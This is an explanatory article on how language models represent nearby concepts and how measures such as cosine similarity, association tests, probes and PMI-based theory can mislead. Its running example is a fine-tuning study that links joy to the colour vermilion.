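# How close concepts lie inside language models, and how unexpected associations form

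## What it means for two concepts to be close in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector for "dog" lies closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair". Most words with nearby vectors are related in meaning, but training can also link concepts that have little to do with each other. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained several models on invented texts, one of which links joy to the colour vermilion. Whether this training moved the two concepts closer inside a model, and how to tell, depends on which of the model's many vectors represent joy and vermilion and on what "closer" means.

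### From token to next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while a rarer word such as "vermilion" may well take several. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens.

A language model first looks up each token in a table that has one row per token. That row is the token's embedding, a vector that stays the same whatever the surrounding text. According to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*, an embedding has 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3 model and 12,288 in GPT-3.

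The embedding then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block changes the vector at every position in two steps. An attention step compares the vector with those at earlier positions and adds a weighted sum of them, with the most weight on the best matches. A small feedforward network then computes a further change from the vector alone and adds that too. The block's output for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its hidden state differs between a sentence about money and one about trees beside a pond, an example from the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book.

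At the far end the model has a second table, which contains an output vector for each token, its unembedding. The dot product of the last hidden state with an unembedding (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) is that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(h(x) · u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · u(v))

Here h(x) is the last hidden state after the text x, u(y) is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so raising one token's score by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to every other token.

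Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers in its tables and blocks. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the text has vermilion after "the color", the step moves the unembedding of vermilion's first token towards the hidden state at "color". It moves the unembeddings of other tokens away from that hidden state, each in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The step also changes the embeddings of words in the text and the weights of the blocks. Because every text goes through the same blocks, a step taken for one sentence can alter the hidden states of sentences on different subjects.

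Developers first train a model this way on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers.

### Concepts, features and directions

People have a concept of joy, but whether a model has anything corresponding to it is an empirical question. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a model does represent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies the word broadly, to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a model's internal vectors or to change by intervening on them. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features as directions, so that the further a hidden state lies along a certain direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In Anthropic's Claude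 3 Sonnet, researchers found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased its strength, the model wrote about the bridge. An older example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

A model's features may not match the concepts people use. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, to tell black stones from white ones, but the probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes that told "my stone" from "your stone" were 99% accurate. Someone who tested only for black and white would have concluded that the network tracked the board poorly. Also, not every feature is a single direction. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

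A researcher could represent vermilion by the embeddings of its tokens, their unembeddings, the hidden states in sentences that mention the colour, or a direction extracted from many such sentences. Two studies that choose different representations can disagree without either being mistaken.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

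cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. Jurafsky and Martin give a two-dimensional example, listing how often certain words occur near "pie" and near "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are 442 and 2 for "cherry", 60 and 0 for "strawberry", and 5 and 1,670 for "digital". If "pie" is the horizontal axis and "computer" the vertical, the arrows for "cherry" and "strawberry" lie almost flat and the arrow for "digital" stands almost upright. The cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 1.00 to two decimal places, even though the arrow for "cherry" is about seven times as long, because cosine depends only on the angle. For "cherry" and "digital" it is (442 × 5 + 2 × 1,670) / (442 × 1,670), or about 0.008. The same arithmetic applies to the vectors in a language model, which have thousands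 of dimensions and contain negative numbers.

### Three senses of closeness

When researchers report that two concepts are close, they may have observed any of three things:

- Similar vectors: the vectors for the two concepts point in similar directions.
- Read-out: one concept can be read from the hidden states where the other is present, as when a probe for vermilion responds to sentences about joy.
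- Raised probability: a mention of one concept makes the other more probable in the model's output.

These often go together, and it is tempting to infer one from another. The inference can fail in every direction.

Two concepts can have similar vectors even when nothing else connects them. Suppose the unembedding of joy is (1, 0) and that of vermilion is (0, 1), which makes them perpendicular. Adding (10, 10) to every unembedding in the vocabulary turns the pair into (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine of 0.995. Every token's score changes by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same. The hidden states don't change either, so probing them gives the same results as before. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a more general change of coordinates, which subtracts a constant vector from all unembeddings and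 multiplies them by a matrix, with a compensating change to the hidden states. This changes the angles between unembeddings without changing the probabilities.

Read-out can also occur when two concepts have dissimilar directions and the one being read has no effect on the output. Suppose a model's hidden states store joy along (1, 0) and vermilion along (0, 1). A hidden state of (10, 1) is then mostly joy with a trace of vermilion. The two directions are perpendicular, yet a probe can read the second number, and if nothing later in the model uses that number, it does not affect the output. The Othello network is a real case of content that a probe can read but that is never stated in the output, since the network outputs only moves and no move means "my stone is on this square". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports related evidence from language models, including a replication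 on Qwen 3.6 27B, that hidden states store intermediate results which researchers can read out during processing.

Two concepts can also be close in that mentioning one makes the other more probable in the output. For example, a prompt might mention joy, continue for a sentence or two and end with "its colour is". If vermilion is more probable there than after the same prompt with grief in place of joy, the model links joy and vermilion in its output. Their embeddings may still be perpendicular, and the hidden state at the word joy need not contain any trace of vermilion, since a later block can retrieve joy through attention and add the colour only at the last word. But the final hidden state at that last word must contain whatever raises vermilion's probability, because the model computes the token scores from it.

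Sun and colleagues measured the probability of a key word before and after training, not distances between internal vectors. A rise in that probability could mean that joy now makes vermilion more probable, or that any mention of colour does. The comparison with grief helps distinguish these two explanations.

There is some theory on when different tests must agree. Lee and colleagues list three versions of the linear representation hypothesis for a single concept, such as the change from male to female: its word pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure it, and adding a vector can change it. Work they review unifies the three by choosing a suitable inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. That result covers only a model's last layer and one concept at a time, so it doesn't justify using the cosine between joy and vermilion to predict what the model will write.

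### Occurring together and sharing contexts

Two concepts can be related because they turn up in the same events and sentences, like coffee and cup, or because one can take the other's place, like coffee and tea. People drink, pour and add milk to both coffee and tea. Linguists call the first relation syntagmatic and the second paradigmatic. *The Corpus Replication Task* (2018) illustrates the first with hermetically and sealed, and the second with apple and pear. Two words can have the second relation with little of the first. Father and dad, an example in *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), seldom occur side by side but tend to occur with the same other words.

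A measurement of closeness picks up different relations depending on which vectors it compares. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues trained word2vec on about 618 million search queries (*A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, 2016). Word2vec is an early program that learns word vectors by predicting words from the words around them. Like a language model, it has a table of input vectors and a table of output vectors. Among the input vectors, the nearest neighbours of yale were harvard, nyu and cornell. When they compared the input vector of yale with the output vectors, the nearest were faculty, alumni and orientation. *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) reports the same split for cat, which is close to kitten in one comparison and to burglar (from "cat burglar") in the other.

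Similar patterns appear in transformers. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for a simplified transformer's weights early in training and found that they combine three statistics of the text. In a collection of simple stories, one statistic linked red to truck and balloon, words that directly follow it. Another linked fish to pond and lake, which occur earlier in the same passage. The third linked happy to sad, excited and scared, which tend to follow the same words as happy does. Happy and sad are opposites, so words that appear in similar contexts don't necessarily have similar meanings.

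In the embeddings of trained models, words of the same type tend to lie close together. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, found groups of personal names, places, numbers and colours in the embeddings of Llama 3 and other models. For the model Albert, the groups of names and places matched outside lists with an average precision of 0.81 when the researchers linked each token to its 75 nearest neighbours.

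The sentence about joy and vermilion makes the two words occur together, but they still mostly have different neighbours, since vermilion appears elsewhere among paints and other reds, and joy among other feelings. Training on the sentence should therefore increase the match between the hidden state just before vermilion and the unembedding of vermilion, but it might hardly move the embeddings of the two words closer together. A researcher who compared only the embeddings might find no change, even if the model now completes the sentence with vermilion every time.

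### Unexpected associations

An association is unexpected if neither the meanings of the concepts nor the trainer's purpose would lead someone to predict it. Sun and colleagues trained their models to link joy with vermilion, so that link is not unexpected. After the same training, one of their models also answered that polluted water can be vermilion, which is an unexpected association.

Such associations have several possible sources. They may come from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences in which a professor is "he" may link professors with male pronouns. The model may also have more features than dimensions, so that it can give them only almost perpendicular directions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that this lets features interfere with one another. A new association may also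 form as a side effect of learning other links, because training on one text changes weights that the model uses for all texts. Some apparent associations are measurement errors. For example, if all the vectors in a model share a large component, any two words picked at random can have a high cosine.

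## How closeness is measured, and how the measurements mislead

Most measurements of closeness start from the cosine between two vectors. Some average many cosines into a single score, and others correlate whole tables of them. Probing uses a trained classifier instead. Any of these methods can show a link between joy and vermilion that the model does not have, or miss one that it does.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

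A single cosine is hard to interpret, because 0.3 may be high in one model and low in another. Researchers therefore often find the nearest neighbours of "joy" by computing its cosine with every other word in the vocabulary and ranking the results. If "vermilion" rises from 9,000th place to 40th during training, it has passed thousands of words, so a general rise in cosines cannot be the whole explanation. But "vermilion" may have moved closer to most words, not just to "joy".

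Subtracting the mean vector corrects for a component that all vectors share, which would otherwise inflate every cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1. If every word in a model has a first coordinate of about 10, that coordinate does not help tell words apart, so the cosine after subtraction is more informative.

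Subtracting the mean does not help when one coordinate varies so widely that it swamps the others. When vectors crowd into a few directions, for either reason, researchers call them anisotropic. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this crowding in 19 models, using one vector per sentence. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 held 41% of the variance. Two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996, so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 is less alike than average.

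Parupudi then compared cosine with 18 other measures, checking how well each ranked sentence pairs against reference labels such as similarity ratings. In the ten models with well-spread variance, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. In the nine crowded models, the average margin was 0.055, and the best alternative was a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates, so a huge coordinate counts only as the largest, whatever its size. Across the 19 models, the share of variance in a model's largest coordinate predicted the margin with a rank correlation of 0.86. A model's training was a less reliable guide. E5-Mistral was crowded even though its developers trained it for cosine comparisons, while multilingual BERT, a plain language model, was not.

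In the crowded models, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the well-spread models, however, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those directions carried information about meaning. It therefore makes sense to check how crowded a model is before applying the correction. The datasets consist of short texts, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to single words.

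### Rescaling the axes

A change of coordinates can alter the angles between unembeddings without affecting the output. Suppose two tokens have the unembeddings (1, 1) and (1, -1), which are perpendicular. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding turns these into (2, 1) and (2, -1), which have a cosine of (4 - 1)/5, or 0.6. Halving the first coordinate of every last hidden state then keeps all the scores, and therefore all the probabilities, the same. For example, a hidden state of (3, 2) originally gave the first token a score of 3 + 2 = 5. The hidden state becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 5.

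Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that training can leave the cosines between vectors undetermined. They studied linear recommendation models, which have a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training normally includes a penalty that keeps the numbers in the vectors small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, any stretching of the item vectors fits the data equally well, provided that the user vectors shrink to match. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such stretching makes the cosine between any two different items zero without changing the predictions. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether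 they measure similarity well. Their proofs cover only linear models, although they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried the same manipulation on small trained networks, multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after. Of all the states on either list, 72% were on both, so one or two of the ten neighbours had changed. In a network that classifies photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images.

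Neither network was a language model, and Cain notes that normalisation layers in large transformers may restrict which coordinate changes are possible. Fine-tuning also starts from one fixed set of coordinates, so comparing a model with its own earlier version is safer than comparing two models trained separately. Still, a claim about distance in hidden states assumes a choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that even the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

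The changes so far are all linear. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that if two models have exactly the same output probabilities, then under a mild condition a linear map turns one model's last hidden states into the other's. If the probabilities are only almost equal, this need not hold even approximately. They constructed pairs of models that both put nearly all the probability on the same token but differ in which tokens have neighbouring vectors. That difference affects only the small probabilities of the remaining tokens. The outputs can therefore be arbitrarily similar even though no linear map comes close to matching the hidden states. In principle, vermilion could have quite different neighbours with hardly any effect on what a model writes.

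### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test in 2017 to find out whether two groups of words differ in their associations, for example whether flower names lie closer than insect names to pleasant words. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, give the formulas. The association of a word w with one set of attribute words A, as against another set B, is

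s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

For two equally large groups of words X and Y, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Take two flowers and two insects, with these invented cosines:

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
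| daisy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| moth | 0.3 | 0.4 | -0.1 |
| wasp | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.3 |

The flowers average 0.2 and the insects -0.2, a difference of 0.4. The sample standard deviation of the four values is 0.26, so d is about 1.55. To judge significance, researchers reassign the words to two equal groups in every possible way and count how often the difference is larger than the real one. Four words allow only six assignments, and the real one gives the largest difference. Chance alone would produce that result one time in six, so a serious test needs longer lists.

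Because s is a difference between two averages, anything that raises all cosines equally cancels out. But d has no fixed scale. If the four values of s were 0.003, 0.001, -0.001 and -0.003, as might happen in a space as crowded as GPT-2's, d would still be 1.55. Since d measures how consistently two groups differ, reporting only d before and after training would not show whether any distance had changed.

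The result also depends on which vectors are used. Tan and Celis ran the test on BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words, using short sentences containing male or female names. They tested whether male names were linked to careers and female names to family. When they used one vector for each whole sentence, the effect size for one version of BERT was -0.74, the reverse of the stereotype. When they used the hidden state of the name itself, it was +0.67.

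### Word frequency

Words that are common in the training text have systematically different vectors from rare ones. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. Zhou and colleagues counted the meanings as the same if the cosine of the word's two hidden states in BERT exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on their training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts had labelled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold.

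Common words tend to have more meanings, but the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses. They suspect the cause is geometric. The hidden states of a common word spread over a larger region, and the radius of the smallest sphere around ten of them correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Correcting for frequency by adding it to cosine as a predictor of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

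Frequency has also produced a false finding of bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors on Twitter messages from 214 metropolitan areas of the United States and used the association test to measure how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were in each area. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the area's average result on a reaction-time test of implicit racial bias. The association fell to 0.06, which is not statistically significant, once they accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones.

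Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group words by frequency. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, and the test then indicates bias. Controlling for poverty, education, population density and other standard variables had barely reduced the correlation. The researchers conclude that the score was a noisy measure of how rare the names were, not that these areas were free of prejudice.

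The same error can occur in experiments that train a model on new texts. A thousand sentences that link joy with vermilion also make "vermilion" more common in the training data, which could by itself change the word's cosine similarity to many other words. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train a second copy of the model on the same number of sentences that mention vermilion but not joy.

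### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes the probability of each possible label from a hidden state h:

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The researcher fits the probe's matrix A and vector b on labelled examples, then measures its accuracy on new ones. A probe can pick up traces of information that hardly affect any cosine, but it may also learn the task from its own training examples. With enough parameters and data, it could label "dog" as a noun by recognising the word and memorising the answer.

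Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on this. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in all sentences. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

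| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

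*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks of this kind for not resembling language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), two tests disagreed about the selectivity of a method that obtains the labels by prompting the model. The method reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, though a different test had found it the most selective. The control's assumption that hidden states hold no information about random labels fails if each word always has the same label, because a hidden state that identifies the word then also determines the label.

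Both objections concern the design of the control, and researchers still use such controls. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property. Other work adapts the control to the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will correct an answer given without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by recognising position. The controls therefore include probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than these controls. The average margin for LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.284, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

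A probe for vermilion may have learned to detect colour in general if its training examples contrast sentences about vermilion with sentences that mention no colour. If the probe responds to sentences about joy, researchers should check that a probe for another colour, such as turquoise, does not respond to the same sentences before they conclude that the model links joy with vermilion.

### Representational similarity analysis

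Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly two models, layers or stages of training arrange a whole set of concepts. For each of the two, the researcher fills a table with the distance between every pair of concepts, often 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. The result is the correlation between the n(n - 1)/2 distances in one table and those in the other, where n is the number of concepts. The method uses only distances within each set of vectors, so the two sets can have different numbers of dimensions.

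Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applied the method to LLaMA3-70B. They put solved examples in the prompt, then gave the model descriptions of objects and had it predict the right word for each. The table of distances for one example correlated at 0.800 with the table for 120 examples, and the table for 24 examples correlated at 0.970. The more closely a table matched the one for 120 examples, the more often the model predicted the right word.

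The method is poorly suited to detecting a change in one pair. A table for 1,000 concepts has 499,500 distances, and the one between joy and vermilion could fall to zero without visibly affecting the correlation. A correlation also can't detect a uniform change. If three distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 shrink to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is still exactly 1. Tables built from cosines are also affected by offsets, rescaling and frequency, as cosines themselves are. The method does help show whether training rearranged the whole space or only part of it.

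### An inner product that does not depend on the axes

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed a remedy for the problem of rescaling. Training depends on a model's vectors only through the probabilities they produce. Those probabilities stay the same if every unembedding u is replaced by Au + b, for any invertible matrix A and any vector b, and the hidden states change to match. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the original unembeddings or the ordinary dot product, so an inner product has to be chosen on some other basis.

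The principle they chose concerns concepts that can vary independently. They represent a concept by a difference between unembeddings, such as "queen" minus "king" for the change from male to female, averaged over many such pairs. The change from English to French can vary independently of it, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call such concepts causally separable and require their directions to be perpendicular. To get from this requirement to a formula, they assume that the two concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. If a word picked at random is French, for instance, that says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. A whole family of inner products then meets the requirement, and they use the simplest, the causal inner product:

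⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which describes how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot. Whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that every direction has variance 1, and then taking the ordinary dot product gives the same result.

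In the earlier example, suppose both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The product of (1, 1) and (1, -1) is then 1 - 1 = 0. Doubling the first coordinate multiplies its variance by 4, so the product of (2, 1) and (2, -1) is (2 × 2)/4 - 1, which is still 0, whereas the ordinary cosine rose to 0.6. Any matrix A cancels out of the formula in the same way, and a shared offset disappears because each concept is a difference between two vectors.

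Park, Choe and Veitch tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as the verb forms or the pairs of languages, had larger products. They also used the formula to convert the male-to-female direction into a vector they could add to hidden states. After "Long live the", adding enough of this vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". It did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

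Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B are also nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/64). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this objection to related work on categories and hierarchies of concepts, calling that work's findings of orthogonality trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The larger inner products between related concepts are more informative, since random directions would not produce them.

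The remedy's inventors acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing one member of the family and that they do not cover hidden states before the last layer. Whitening can also amplify noise. In Cain's digit network, the variance of the hidden states ranged from 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another, and whitening stretches the first about 50 times as much as the second. To compare joy with vermilion, a researcher must also choose a contrast for each, because the formula applies to differences, such as joy minus grief and vermilion minus turquoise. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the method, treating products near zero as a sign that concepts are separable and larger ones as a sign of remaining association.

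Some of the same researchers have since argued that no flat geometry is sufficient. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that equal differences in score are not equal differences in probability. Raising a token's score by 1 takes its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.001 only to 0.0027. They propose that two hidden states are close if they lead to similar predictions, and they measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q:

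D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum runs over all tokens y. It depends only on probabilities, so a change of coordinates that preserves them does not affect it. But it compares two contexts rather than two words, and the theory applies directly only to layers that feed a softmax.

### Showing that training brought two concepts closer

Suppose a researcher trains a model on the sentence about joy and vermilion and finds that their cosine has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. Before crediting the sentence with bringing the concepts closer, the researcher needs five things:

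- A measurement before and after training, with the same prompts and the same kind of vector. A high cosine afterwards may simply have been there from the start.
- Control pairs, such as joy with other equally rare colours and vermilion with other feelings. If their cosines rose by 0.12 on average, only 0.03 of the rise of 0.15 is specific to joy and vermilion. A second copy of the model, trained on sentences that mention vermilion without joy, controls for frequency.
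- A correction for movement of the whole space. The researcher can subtract the mean vector, computed separately before and after training, and check whether the result also holds after whitening. Nearest-neighbour ranks and a table of distances for many other words can show how much the rest of the vocabulary moved.
- Results for the embeddings, for hidden states at several layers and for the unembeddings. Training can change one of these and hardly move another. Reporting only the layer with the largest change would exaggerate the effect.
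- A test of the output. The probability of vermilion should rise more after a mention of joy than after a mention of grief. Priming scores and leakage rates, which later sections explain, measure effects on output directly. To show that the change in the vectors is responsible, the researcher can also undo it, for example by removing the new component from the hidden states for joy, and check whether the probability of vermilion falls back.

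## Theory: why words that occur together end up close

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so researchers can calculate its vectors almost entirely from counts of these co-occurrences. The calculation shows how far a given number of repeated sentences should move two words' vectors, and why some words end up close even though they rarely appear in the same sentence. Transformers also use word order and much longer contexts, so the theory only partly applies to them.

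### Pointwise mutual information

The word "the" occurs near almost every other word simply because it is common. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability that a randomly chosen window of text, such as a run of ten words, contains both x and y. P(x) is the probability that it contains x, and P(y) that it contains y. PMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if they do so less often. With natural logarithms, a PMI of 1 means the words occur together about 2.7 times as often as chance predicts.

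Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 windows, and two rare words occur in 1,000 windows each and share one. By chance, they would share 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 window, so their PMI is 0. If 100 windows containing both words are added, each word occurs in 1,100 windows, and they share 101 out of 1,000,100. The ratio of actual to expected shared windows is then 101 × 1,000,100 / 1,100², or about 83.5, and PMI rises to 4.4. If each word instead occurs in 100,000 windows and they share 10,000, PMI also starts at 0, but the same 100 additions raise the ratio only to 1.008 and PMI to 0.008.

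The table extends the example to other numbers of added windows, and to a rare word paired with a common one (1,000 and 100,000 windows, 100 of them shared):

| Windows added | PMI, two rare words | PMI, one rare and one common | PMI, two common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.085 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 4.42 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 5.52 | 1.70 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 2.13 | 0.51 |

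Joy is a fairly common word and vermilion a rare one, so the middle column fits them best. For two rare words, a single chance co-occurrence doubles the ratio, which is one way unrelated words become linked in a corpus. After about 1,000 additions, the PMI of the rare pair starts to fall because the additions have made both words common, and after 10,000 it is no higher than after 100.

### What word2vec's training aims at

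For each pair of neighbouring words in the text, word2vec's training raises σ(a · b), where a is the input vector of one word, b is the output vector of the other and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It also draws k random words for each real neighbour and lowers the same quantity for them. If two words occur together n times and chance predicts m times, training in effect maximises

n log σ(s) + k m log σ(−s)

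where s is their dot product. At the maximum, n σ(−s) = k m σ(s). Since σ(s)/σ(−s) is eˢ, this gives eˢ = n/(km). The ratio n/m is the one inside the logarithm of PMI, so

s = PMI − log k

Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Word2vec's training amounts to factorising a PMI matrix, although it never computes PMI. It finds two smaller tables whose product approximates the large table of PMI values for all word pairs. With k = 5, the 100 added windows in the example raise the target for the rare pair's dot product from -1.6 to 2.8.

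The vectors reach these targets exactly only if they have enough dimensions to set every dot product independently, and in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors for 189,533 words on Wikipedia, and even with 1,000 dimensions the result fell 6 to 7% short of the best possible value of the training objective. When word2vec can't match every target, its training objective allows larger errors on infrequent pairs than on frequent ones. So although the target for a rare pair changes a lot, it affects the vectors less than the target for a common pair does.

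### Direct links and shared contexts

The formula relates the input vector of one word to the output vector of another. Most studies instead compare two input vectors. Levy and Goldberg had an intuition that words in similar contexts should get similar input vectors, but they knew of no formal proof.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that they could solve. They gave each word a single vector and weighted all pairs of words equally. The solution depends on a normalised co-occurrence matrix M:

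M(x, y) = [P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)] / [½ (P(x, y) + P(x)P(y))]

M equals 2 tanh(PMI/2), so it is almost the same as PMI when PMI is near zero but stays between -2 and 2. For the two rare words above, adding ten windows raises M from 0 to 1.66, and adding another 90 raises it only to 1.95.

An eigenvector of M is a pattern that assigns a number to every word and that M only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. M is the sum of all its patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue λ. A model with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinate of word x along pattern φ is

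w(x) = √λ · φ(x)

To test this, Karkada, Simon and colleagues computed 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words directly from Wikipedia counts. The vectors solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Vectors computed in the same way from PMI solved only 8.4%. PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together and strongly negative for those that rarely do, so these pairs largely determine a least-squares fit.

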